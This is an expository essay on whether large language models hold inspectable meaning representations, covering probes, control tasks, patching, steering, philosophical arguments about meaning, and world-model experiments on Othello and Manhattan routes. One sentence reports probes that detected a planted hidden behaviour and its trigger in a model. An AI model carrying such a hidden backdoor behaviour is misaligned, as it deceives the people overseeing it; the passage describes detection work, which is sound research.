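# Whether large language models have meaning representations we can inspect, and what this implies for their reliability

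## What a language model computes and what a meaning representation would be

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their output is often right, but it can also contradict itself or make unsupported claims, and it reads equally fluently either way. Researchers therefore want to know whether a model internally represents what its sentences mean. If it does, an observer might be able to catch errors by inspecting that representation; otherwise, checks on the model's reliability have to come from outside it.

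Developers train a language model to predict how a text continues, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject the sceptical inference that such training yields only a very large version of an older kind of model, one that counted how often "The best pet is a" came before "dog" and how often before "cat". The task a model is trained on reveals little about how the model performs it. Counting word sequences is one way to predict text, but keeping track of what the text describes may be a better way when the text is too new for any count to cover it. Philosophers have rival theories of what makes an internal state a representation of something, but all of them need some account of what the model computes.

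### From the prompt to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Suppose a doctor's letter contains the sentence "She is allergic to penicillin". At the bottom of the stack, the activation at "penicillin" reflects little more than that token. Each layer has two parts that change the activation, so further up it may reflect much of the sentence.

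Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a weight for every earlier position, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and adds in a correspondingly weighted mixture of what those positions hold. In this way information about "allergic" can arrive at "penicillin". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It transforms what is already there and often supplies facts that the model retained from training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step as a sum, leaving aside some rescaling:

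h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activations after layer ℓ, and the other two terms are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP. The layer adds both outputs to a running total, called the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from this total. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

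Researchers mostly look for meaning in such a total by looking for directions. A direction φ is a list of numbers as long as the activation h. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, φ·h, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction. That number may track a property of the passage, such as whether it is about medicine. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions. In its strong form, every activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, and in its weak form, only some concepts have a direction. Barez and colleagues report a good deal of support for the weak form and counterexamples to the strong one, such as concepts that occupy a curved surface in activation space. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

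Individual neurons, the single entries in these lists, are a worse place to look for concepts because they often respond to several unrelated ones. One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts in an activation than the activation has entries, so the concepts must share entries. This remains a hypothesis for large language models.

### The clinic record

An explicit meaning representation looks quite different. For example, a family doctor writes in a letter that a patient, R, is allergic to penicillin. A colleague relies on the letter when treating R's throat infection and chooses another antibiotic. Later, a skin test for the allergy comes back negative.

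A logician would write the doctor's claim as Allergic(r, penicillin) and the test result as ¬Allergic(r, penicillin), where ¬ means "not". A general rule might be ∀x (Allergic(x, penicillin) → Avoid(x, penicillin)), which means that every patient x who is allergic to penicillin should avoid it. These formulas are logical forms. They have separate parts, and the same part can appear in many formulas, so a program can match the doctor's claim against the rule and derive Avoid(r, penicillin). It can also recognise the contradiction, because the test result is the doctor's claim with ¬ in front. A program couldn't match the English wording in this way, because the doctor may have written "came out in hives after a course of penicillin" and the laboratory "skin test negative", which have no word in common.

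The formulas do not yet show who made a claim or what depends on it. Researchers in artificial intelligence built truth maintenance systems for that purpose. Doyle published an influential one in 1979, and *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) presented a redesign. In both designs, the reasoning program has two parts. A problem solver uses the inner structure of the formulas to draw inferences. The truth maintenance system treats each formula as an unanalysed symbol and records which formulas depend on which others.

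In the 1979 design, every claim is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). A justification for a claim lists other claims that must be in and, sometimes, claims that must be out. For example, the allergy claim could be in as long as "the letter is mistaken" is out. When the system finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the underlying assumptions, picks one to reject, and adds a justification that defeats it. If it rejects the assumption that the letter is correct, the allergy claim goes out, and so does the treatment plan. De Kleer objected that such a system can represent only one consistent state at a time, which makes it impossible to compare two plausible solutions side by side.

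His own system attaches to each claim a label, which lists the sets of assumptions under which the claim holds. Let L be the decision to accept the letter, T the decision to accept the test, and D the decision to accept the diagnosis of a throat infection that needs treatment. The record then looks like this:

| Claim | Justification | Label |
|---|---|---|
| R is allergic to penicillin | L | {L} |
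| R is not allergic to penicillin | T | {T} |
| R needs an antibiotic | D | {D} |
| Plan: an antibiotic other than penicillin | R is allergic; R needs an antibiotic | {L, D} |

Now the problem solver registers that the two allergy claims cannot both hold. The system combines their labels and stores {L, T} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all hold together. This identifies the letter and the test as the sources of the contradiction. The contradiction doesn't affect the claim that R needs an antibiotic, and each allergy claim still holds under its own assumption. Only a claim that needed both L and T would lose all its support.

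A doctor who trusts the test works under the assumptions {T, D}. To see whether the plan still holds, the system checks whether {L, D} is contained in {T, D}. It is not, so the plan no longer holds. If the colleague had given a second, independent reason for avoiding penicillin, such as an interaction with another drug, the label would contain a second set of assumptions and the plan might still hold. The doctor can also look at what follows under {L, D} and compare the two courses of action before she decides.

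The system never examines the content of a claim, so something else must translate the letter into a formula and record when two formulas contradict each other. If the formulas included dates, an allergy ten years ago and a negative test last week would not contradict each other until somebody added a rule that allergies persist. Doyle warned that his system does not keep beliefs consistent in any important sense. It only keeps them acceptable given the recorded justifications. If a letter is wrong and nobody challenges it, the system keeps its claim and everything inferred from it.

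### Four questions about a network

Suppose a language model receives the letter, the test result and the diagnosis as text, and writes a treatment plan. The arithmetic of the residual stream has no dedicated place for justifications or labels, but training might still have produced something that serves some of the same functions. Whether it has done so involves four separate questions, and people often answer one of them and draw a conclusion about another.

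The first question, presence, is whether the activations contain the information that a doctor reported an allergy. The second, organisation, is whether the model builds that information from parts it reuses for other patients and drugs, or represents it as a single unit specific to this case. The third, use, is whether the plan the model writes depends on the information. The fourth, readability, is whether an outside observer can extract the information with a method whose readings the observer can check against what the model does.

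The four questions can have different answers. A network may contain information that it doesn't use, left over from an earlier step of processing. It may also use information that people can't read, since it can draw distinctions for which they have no words. A direction might control the plan whenever the drug is penicillin but do nothing when the drug is a sulfonamide. In that case the information is in use and an observer can read it, but the direction is not a reusable part. In a truth maintenance system the answer to all four questions is yes by design, which may be one reason people fail to distinguish them when they discuss networks.

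Beckmann and Queloz discuss a direction that was sensitive, specific and causally effective. Researchers at Anthropic used a learned dictionary of features to find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It was sensitive to descriptions of the bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. A direction for famous landmarks could also respond to these, but this one was specific, since only the bridge produced its strongest responses. It also had a causal effect. When the researchers amplified it, the model steered every conversation to the bridge, and named the bridge when a user asked for the most calorific item at McDonald's.

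### Probes, and how they mislead

The usual test for presence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. For the allergy, an experimenter would collect many clinic letters, label each by whether it reports an allergy, run them through the model and save the activations at one layer. A linear probe then learns a weight for each entry of the activation, sums the weighted entries and converts the total into a yes or no. If the probe does well on letters it was not trained on, an observer can decode the property from that layer.

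The meaning of the score is less clear. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats it as depending on the probe and its training data as well as on the model and its training data. A probe for allergies may detect only the word "allergic", and would then misclassify a patient who is "not allergic to anything". A more basic problem is that the probe may have learned the task on its own, in which case its success reflects the probe rather than the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) observes that if an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

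Their remedy is the control task. They took part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on from a set of 45 tags, and made a control version by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, before the present architecture became dominant, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes would have seemed equally good on the real task alone. In a related task, where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, one MLP probe did slightly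 better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can change which layer seems to hold the information. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

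The method has its own weakness. In experiments for *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on a control task of this type, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the activations may still help solve a random task. That seems right, since the activations carry word identity, which determines the answers in the control task. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing probes than for measuring in absolute terms what a model represents.

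Control tasks also have to preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when transplanted into another run. Earlier activations succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by decoding only their position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. This is good evidence that the probes decode more than position, but it doesn't show whether the models use what the probes decode.

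That does not matter for some purposes, such as raising an alarm, which requires only a reliable signal. Barez and colleagues describe probes that detected a planted hidden behaviour in a model almost without error, although the examples used to fit them contained neither the behaviour nor its trigger. But to claim that the model wrote R's plan because it represented her allergy, we have to change that representation and see whether the plan changes.

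### Tests of use

Patching compares two runs of the model, one on the letter with the allergy and one on the same letter with "no known allergies". The experimenter repeats the allergy run but replaces the activation at a chosen layer and position with the one from the run without the allergy. The measure M might be the score the model gives to "penicillin" as the next word of the plan, minus its score for "erythromycin", a common substitute. The effect of the patch is the resulting change in M. If the plan switches to penicillin, the copied activation carried information about the allergy and the model used it. If nothing changes, the experimenter tries another layer or position. A finer version copies only the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction, which tests the probe's finding directly.

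In ablation the experimenter removes something instead. A crude form replaces an activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. A more precise form, amnesic probing, removes only what lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

The new activation h̃ is the old one without its component along w, so a linear probe along w has nothing left to measure. A drop in performance suggests that the model needed the information, provided the removal did not damage anything else. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance does not show that the model did not use the information, because a model may store it in several places or compute the same output another way.

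Steering adds a direction, scaled by a chosen strength, to the model's activations during a run. Experimenters often find the direction by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of texts, here letters that report an allergy and letters that don't, and subtracting one average from the other. If adding the direction makes the model avoid penicillin for a patient with no allergy, the direction has a causal influence on the plan, though perhaps not because it represents an allergy. Adding it can also disturb other features or activate a path the model does not normally use, and a direction that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Careful experimenters also test random directions of the same size and check that unrelated answers don't change.

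Even good interventions usually explain only part of a behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, the components researchers isolate as the mechanism for a behaviour typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of its variance. Some of the rest may be noise, and some may come from a different mechanism that produces the same answers.

### What each view predicts

One view is that a language model only completes patterns, producing likely text without using any representation of the situation. The other is that it uses a representation, though not necessarily one as tidy as the clinic record. These views lead to different expectations about five reliability problems: contradictions, sources, assumptions, confidence and hallucination, which means producing fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

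| Problem | If the model only completes patterns | If the model consults a representation |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | Detection depends on familiar wording and fails when the clash needs unfamiliar phrasing | Detection survives paraphrase, and altering the internal state for one claim removes the clash |
| Sources | The model cites the kind of source that usually accompanies such a claim | The citation changes when experimenters swap the contents of the letter and the test |
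| Assumptions | The plan persists after the letter is discredited, because plans usually persist in text | The plan changes, and conclusions that never rested on the letter stay |
| Confidence | Assured wording follows the genre of the text | Stated confidence follows an internal signal of how well supported the answer is |
| Hallucination | Recalled and invented facts arise in the same way, with no internal difference | The activations differ between the two, even where the wording does not |

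These predictions are less decisive than they look in a table. A model can answer correctly by using a pattern that happens to fit, so good performance on familiar cases doesn't favour either view. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a representation either, because the model may have one and not use it. For example, it could register the clash between the letter and the test and still write the old plan. Behaviour is weak evidence until it has been tested on unfamiliar material, and then alongside interventions.

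The views can also be compatible within one model. Beckmann and Queloz use "parallel mechanisms" to describe how a model can run several different procedures side by side, and they take this as a sign of how far any understanding in these systems is from human understanding. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so different procedures can affect the same prediction. In R's case, one component may raise the score of "penicillin" because the word so often follows "throat infection" in medical text, while another lowers it because of the allergy. The output depends on the balance between them. The allergy may have the larger effect when the drug is common and the letter is plainly worded, while the word association may have the larger effect when the drug is rare or the phrasing is oblique. In that case, the question of whether the model represents meaning has no single answer,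 and it is more useful to establish which mechanism prevails under which conditions.

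## Arguments from philosophy and theory about meaning in text-trained models

Some linguists and philosophers hold that text alone cannot supply meaning, so we can tell that a model trained only on text doesn't represent meaning without looking inside it. Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

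The octopus handles small talk well, but one day the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot work out what advice would help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

The argument behind the story has three premises. First, a language model receives only linguistic form in training, such as letters on a page. Second, meaning is a relation between forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which mostly concerns things outside language. Third, form does not contain enough information for a learner to work out that relation. If all three are true, a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, no matter how much text it is trained on.

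Bender and Koller restricted their claim to models trained on form alone, a premise that fits the octopus better than today's assistants. Developers train a model first on text, then on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked, as Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Many models also learn from images. Bender and Koller's claim does not directly cover such models.

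A more ambitious reply is that the text itself is more than form. On externalist theories of reference, a name refers to a person because a chain of use leads back to that person, whatever the current speaker knows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this defence of language models in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, but they illustrate it with an example. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel proved, and she repeats the claim to her teacher. She knows nothing else about Peano, but her false statement is still about him because she took the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, since its training text came from people who used those words to refer.

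Other critics deny that meaning requires reference to things outside language. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations. Millière and Buckner point out difficulties with this view. If meaning depends on a whole network of relations, any change to the network could alter every meaning in it. It is also unclear whether statistical correlations between words amount to the inferential relations that the theory needs or only resemble them.

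The premise about information is partly empirical, since the story depends on the octopus failing to help the islander fight off a bear. The octopus had only one pair's correspondence to learn from, whereas a language model's training text contains many descriptions of bears, sticks and fights. Current assistants handle the islander's request easily. A defender of the argument can correctly answer that good advice doesn't prove a grasp of meaning, but then the octopus's failure isn't evidence for the argument either.

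### Reference and inference

Much of this disagreement comes from two uses of the word "meaning". Referential meaning links words to things, for example "penicillin" to the drug. Inferential meaning links words to each other through the inferences they support. For example, if R is allergic to penicillin, she is allergic to an antibiotic. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) uses this distinction to sort the literature into five positions.

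| Position | Inferential meaning | Referential meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Reference through structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal organisation mirrors that of the things described |
| Reference through use | Yes | Yes, because the words reached the model through a chain of speakers |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |

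Søgaard suspects that the dispute between "syntax only" and "inference only" is largely verbal. Models are too small to memorise most of their training text, and they can handle text they were not trained on. To infer that someone who buys a car buys a vehicle, a model needs some record that cars are vehicles. So models cannot be relying on memorisation alone, though they could also be using shortcuts that happen to work. Søgaard concedes that syntax and inference are hard to tell apart in practice, because a model that separates nouns from verbs can look much like one that separates things from processes.

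Whether structure can supply reference is a more substantial question. Researchers have aligned word vectors learned separately from two languages, without using a dictionary, well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary from them. They have also found simple mappings from language models' vectors to representations of images and to recordings of brain activity. Søgaard takes these results to show weak referential semantics as well as inferential meaning. He calls it weak because it connects words to another representation of the world, not to the world itself. The image results support him better than the dictionaries do, since a dictionary only connects text with text. But structural similarities are easy to find, and most philosophers who rely on them require that the system's success depend on the similarity. Søgaard cites studies in which models with more similar structure also performed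 better. This is a correlation, and an experiment that changed the similarity and measured the effect on performance would give stronger evidence.

He offers a thought experiment against the chatbots-only position. Suppose a model is already so good at dialogue that training on human feedback leaves every parameter unchanged. The files from before and after this training are identical, but the position implies that only the second has referential meaning. If people copied both files, some copies would understand language and others would not, even though all the copies were identical.

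Søgaard also thinks that chains of use are too permissive on their own. Two models trained on the same text might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". Their histories are the same, but the model that relies on "slams" seems to have learned more about the language. He ends up with a sixth position, that models have both kinds of meaning and that reference depends on internal structure for some words, such as colour terms, and on chains of use for others, such as names.

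The kind of meaning a model has matters a great deal for its reliability. If its words refer through a chain of use, they do so even when the model knows very little about what they refer to, and nothing in its activations could confirm or refute that they refer. But a model that lacks inferential meaning will draw the wrong conclusions, and an observer can look for the internal states behind those conclusions.

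### What a learner could recover from text

How much inferential meaning text could provide in principle is partly a mathematical question. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle stands in for assertions in text, such as a line of code that checks that two quantities are equal. The learner must represent each expression so that two representations match if and only if the expressions have the same value, but it does not need to know what the values are.

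The learner can succeed if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that every expression has the same value in every context. It goes through all expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first expression that the oracle identifies as equal to it. If values can change with context, as the value of a variable in a program does, the task can be uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can complete it. The positive result doesn't carry over to English, which is not strongly transparent, since "she is allergic to it" may be true of one patient and false of another. The negative result concerns only exact success on every expression in certain formal languages, and a learner could fall short of that while getting nearly all ordinary sentences right.

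A more encouraging theorem comes from Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. Let x be "R is allergic to penicillin" and y be "R is allergic to an antibiotic". Under the theorem's assumptions, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(x$) is the probability that it consists of x and then ends. The theorem assumes that speakers are truthful and that they choose each sentence by weighing the information it adds against the effort of producing it. If x entails y, adding y after x gives the reader no new information, and neither does repeating y after y, so only the effort counts in both cases. The odds of adding y rather than stopping are therefore equal.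 If x does not entail y, then y will sometimes add information, so speakers will add it more often and the left-hand side will be larger.

The theorem also assumes a model that matches the true probabilities perfectly, even for odd texts in which someone states the same thing twice. Real speakers fit the theorem's assumptions badly. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on actual models. It detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. They attribute this to redundancy in human writing, for instance when people explain something they have already stated. So text does carry information about entailment, and models pick it up, but the theory is wrong about how that information gets into text. The test uses only output probabilities, so it doesn't show what internal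 state produces them.

### When an internal state is a representation

Philosophers commonly call an internal state a representation only if it carries information about something and the system uses that information. These conditions match the questions of presence and use that arose for the clinic letter. Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If it represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. To count the response to a bee as an error, we need to know what the state is supposed to respond to. Philosophers usually answer that its function is to track flies, because evolution or learning selected it for doing so.

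Once there is a standard of correctness, experimenters can test whether a particular mistake came from a misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for grammar. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject, but the model predicts a plural verb. The experimenter checks whether a probe reads the activation as "plural", then shifts the activation towards "singular" without changing the rest. If the model now predicts a singular verb, the mistake probably came from a misrepresentation.

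For facts about the world, the standard is harder to fix. Suppose the doctor's letter was mistaken and R has no allergy, but an activation in the model registers one. If the activation's function is to help predict text, it performs that function correctly, since the letter reports an allergy. If its function is to track the patient's condition, it is in error. Mollo and Millière argue that next-token prediction alone may not give activations a function that concerns the world, but that later training can, because it rewards factually accurate answers. Inspecting a model may therefore not reveal that a document is false, since the model can represent the document perfectly without registering its falsehood.

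Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have robust internal representations. In their view, models satisfy five conditions drawn from rival theories: a state carries information, causes behaviour, supports recognisable reasoning, mirrors the structure of what it represents, and arose through selection. As evidence of mirrored structure, they cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick on GPT-3, a text-only model. After seeing a few numerical codes for reddish colours paired with their names, GPT-3 could also match codes and names for blues. Patel and Pavlick also tested rotated versions of the colour space to control for memorised pairs. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, which would require stable dispositions to act. Existing truth probes are too brittle to settle whether models have beliefs.

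A single successful intervention is enough to show that a state causes behaviour. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets a higher standard, which she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. It defines tacit knowledge, a middle ground between storing a rule explicitly and merely behaving in accordance with it. A classifier that sorts cats from dogs may behave in accordance with a rule about ears and equally with a rule about pupils, so its behaviour doesn't establish which rule it follows. Tacit knowledge requires three things:

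- The inputs and outputs have meanings.
- One internal component is responsible for all the cases that share a pattern of meaning, such as every question about where the Eiffel Tower is.
- Inputs with similar meanings share a property that brings this component into play.

Davies thought that neural networks would fail the last requirement, because the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes it to require only that similar inputs lie close together in activation space. She calls the evidence preliminary and relies mainly on a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who edited the parameters of an early language model to change facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The changes usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts alone, as we would expect if one component handled all the phrasings. But Hase and colleagues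 later found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, so a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish levels of understanding by how much a model connects. At the conceptual level, a single feature unites different descriptions of the same thing, so that "came out in hives after penicillin" and "penicillin allergy" activate the same direction. At the level of the state of the world, the model links features into facts and tracks changes to them, such as when a later test contradicts the record that patient R has the allergy. At the level of principled understanding, a general procedure replaces a collection of memorised facts. In the clinic, such a procedure might work out which drugs to avoid for any patient and any allergy. Budding's standard falls between the single fact and the general procedure, since it requires one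 component to handle many phrasings but not many facts. None of these standards requires the model to be right, and a component that reliably put the Eiffel Tower in Rome would still meet Budding's.

### Intentions and evidence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs have no meaning, because meaning depends on intentions that models lack. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge her statement false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all language, since any string of marks could have many interpretations and something about its users has to determine which one applies.

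One of their technical objections is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever thing the word refers to. That is true only of the input embedding. In later layers, the activation at "bat" can differ depending on whether the word follows "cave" or "cricket". They reply that even a distinctive vector is open to many interpretations, but this is less of a problem given their own account of intention. They allow intentions to be implicit, and an implicit intention consists of an internal representation that corresponds to what the speaker means and explains what she utters. Whether a model contains such a representation is at least partly an empirical question. They also accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs that are strictly meaningless, so their conclusion does not imply that the outputs are unreliable.

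Kelly accepts in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that models have rich internal structure, but he is concerned about what training discards, which bears more directly on reliability. A model compresses its training text, and in Kelly's view this preserves recurring statistical structure but loses the links between particular claims and their evidence. A model trained on thousands of medical letters may learn a sound generalisation about penicillin and rashes without keeping a link from any one claim to the examination that supported it. It can still write "a skin test confirmed this", whether or not there was a test, because such phrases are common in medical text. Kelly infers that better prediction cannot by itself turn a model's outputs into evidence.

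This argument is persuasive about what a model recalls from training, though it describes only a tendency, since models memorise some passages word for word. Even a memorised citation would not help much, because somebody would still have to check that the source exists and supports the claim. The argument is weaker when the letter is in the prompt, because the model has the document available while it writes, and attention can carry information from a specific sentence to the answer. Experiments on sources are needed to test whether the answer depends on that sentence.

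### What needs an experiment

Philosophical arguments can show what follows from a definition of meaning or reference. If meaning requires intentions that only a being with experience of the world could form, a text-trained model's outputs have no meaning. If reference requires only a chain of use, the model's words refer. Probing the model would not change either conclusion. Similarly, the theorems show what a learner could or could not recover from text under stated assumptions, but someone still has to check whether actual speakers and models meet those assumptions.

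A doctor deciding whether to trust the plan for R needs to know whether the same internal component responds to every wording of the allergy, and whether correcting an activation corrects the plan when it is wrong. Answering these questions requires intervening on the model's internals. Models trained on internet text are hard to study this way because nobody knows exactly which answers the training text already contained. Some of the clearest early results therefore came from small models trained on the moves of a board game, where the experimenters knew the rules and could compute every position.

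## Tests of whether models learn structure or shortcuts

Researchers use small artificial worlds, such as board games, to test whether a network has acquired a world model, an internal representation of the current state and of how each move changes it. The network may instead have learned a collection of shortcuts that give the right answer on most of the data. In a board game, researchers can compare the model's output and what a probe reads from its activations with the true position and the legal moves. They also control the training data, so they can withhold part of the game and see how the model performs.

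### A board that nobody described

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change several discs, and a disc may change colour many times in a game.

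Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each tile where a player can place a disc, and nothing in the data indicated that the tokens stood for places on a board or that there were two colours. One version was trained on tournament games from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal in 5.17% of cases for the tournament version and 0.01% for the random-game version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen, so memorised games cannot explain its accuracy.

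They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. An MLP probe had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer of the version trained on random games, while the same kind of probe had an error rate of about 25% on an untrained copy of the network. This partly answers Hewitt and Liang's worry that a powerful probe may work out the answer by itself.

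To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, the researchers adjusted its activations in small steps until the probe decoded a board with one tile changed, then let the model continue. They counted as errors any legal moves on the altered board that were missing from the model's top predictions and any illegal moves that appeared there. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 on the altered board. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This second result is more impressive because the model could not have found the right moves by recalling a similar game.

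Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. When the researchers relabelled the tiles as "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figure, 99.5%. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a tile by adding a single direction to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation, since the probe may have been trained on the wrong labels.

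The board representation does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often arrived at the correct legal moves before the layer where the probe could read the whole board. Few tiles are empty by then and many of them are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Yet changing the board representation late in the game changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. This looks like what Beckmann and Queloz call parallel mechanisms.

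### A map that does not fit together

A model can pass the usual tests of whether it has learned a system's rules without having learned them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, where they used a street map instead of a game board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) therefore overstates its evidence when it treats results from training on Othello as support for the view that language models internalise the rules of a complex system and do not merely memorise patterns.

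"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model was trained on the shortest routes for taxi rides, another on random walks through the streets. Both seemed to have learned the map, since almost every next turn they predicted was legal and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. Given a new start and destination, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time.

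Vafa and colleagues then looked further ahead than the next turn. When two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, the same continuations are legal after both, so a model that tracks its position should accept the same ones. The compression score measures how often it does. When two routes lead to different situations, some continuations are legal after only one of them. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after that route and rejects after the other. A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

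| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction recall | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

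The shortest-route model's low scores partly reflect its training data. Shortest routes rarely include indirect turns, so the model learns to give those turns little probability even where they are legal. This does not explain why the random-walk model still failed to treat matching situations alike half the time.

In the detour test, the experimenters occasionally replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of replacement at each turn, only about a third of routes would contain a detour, because the shortest routes in the training data average about 40 tokens. The shortest-route model failed on 31% of routes, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make it fail.

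Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when no real street fitted the route. The resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. To test whether the model had the right map but occasionally slipped in writing out directions, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's errors were not random slips.

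Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to explain how a model with such a poor map can predict nearly every turn correctly. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Two different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before their legal moves differ.

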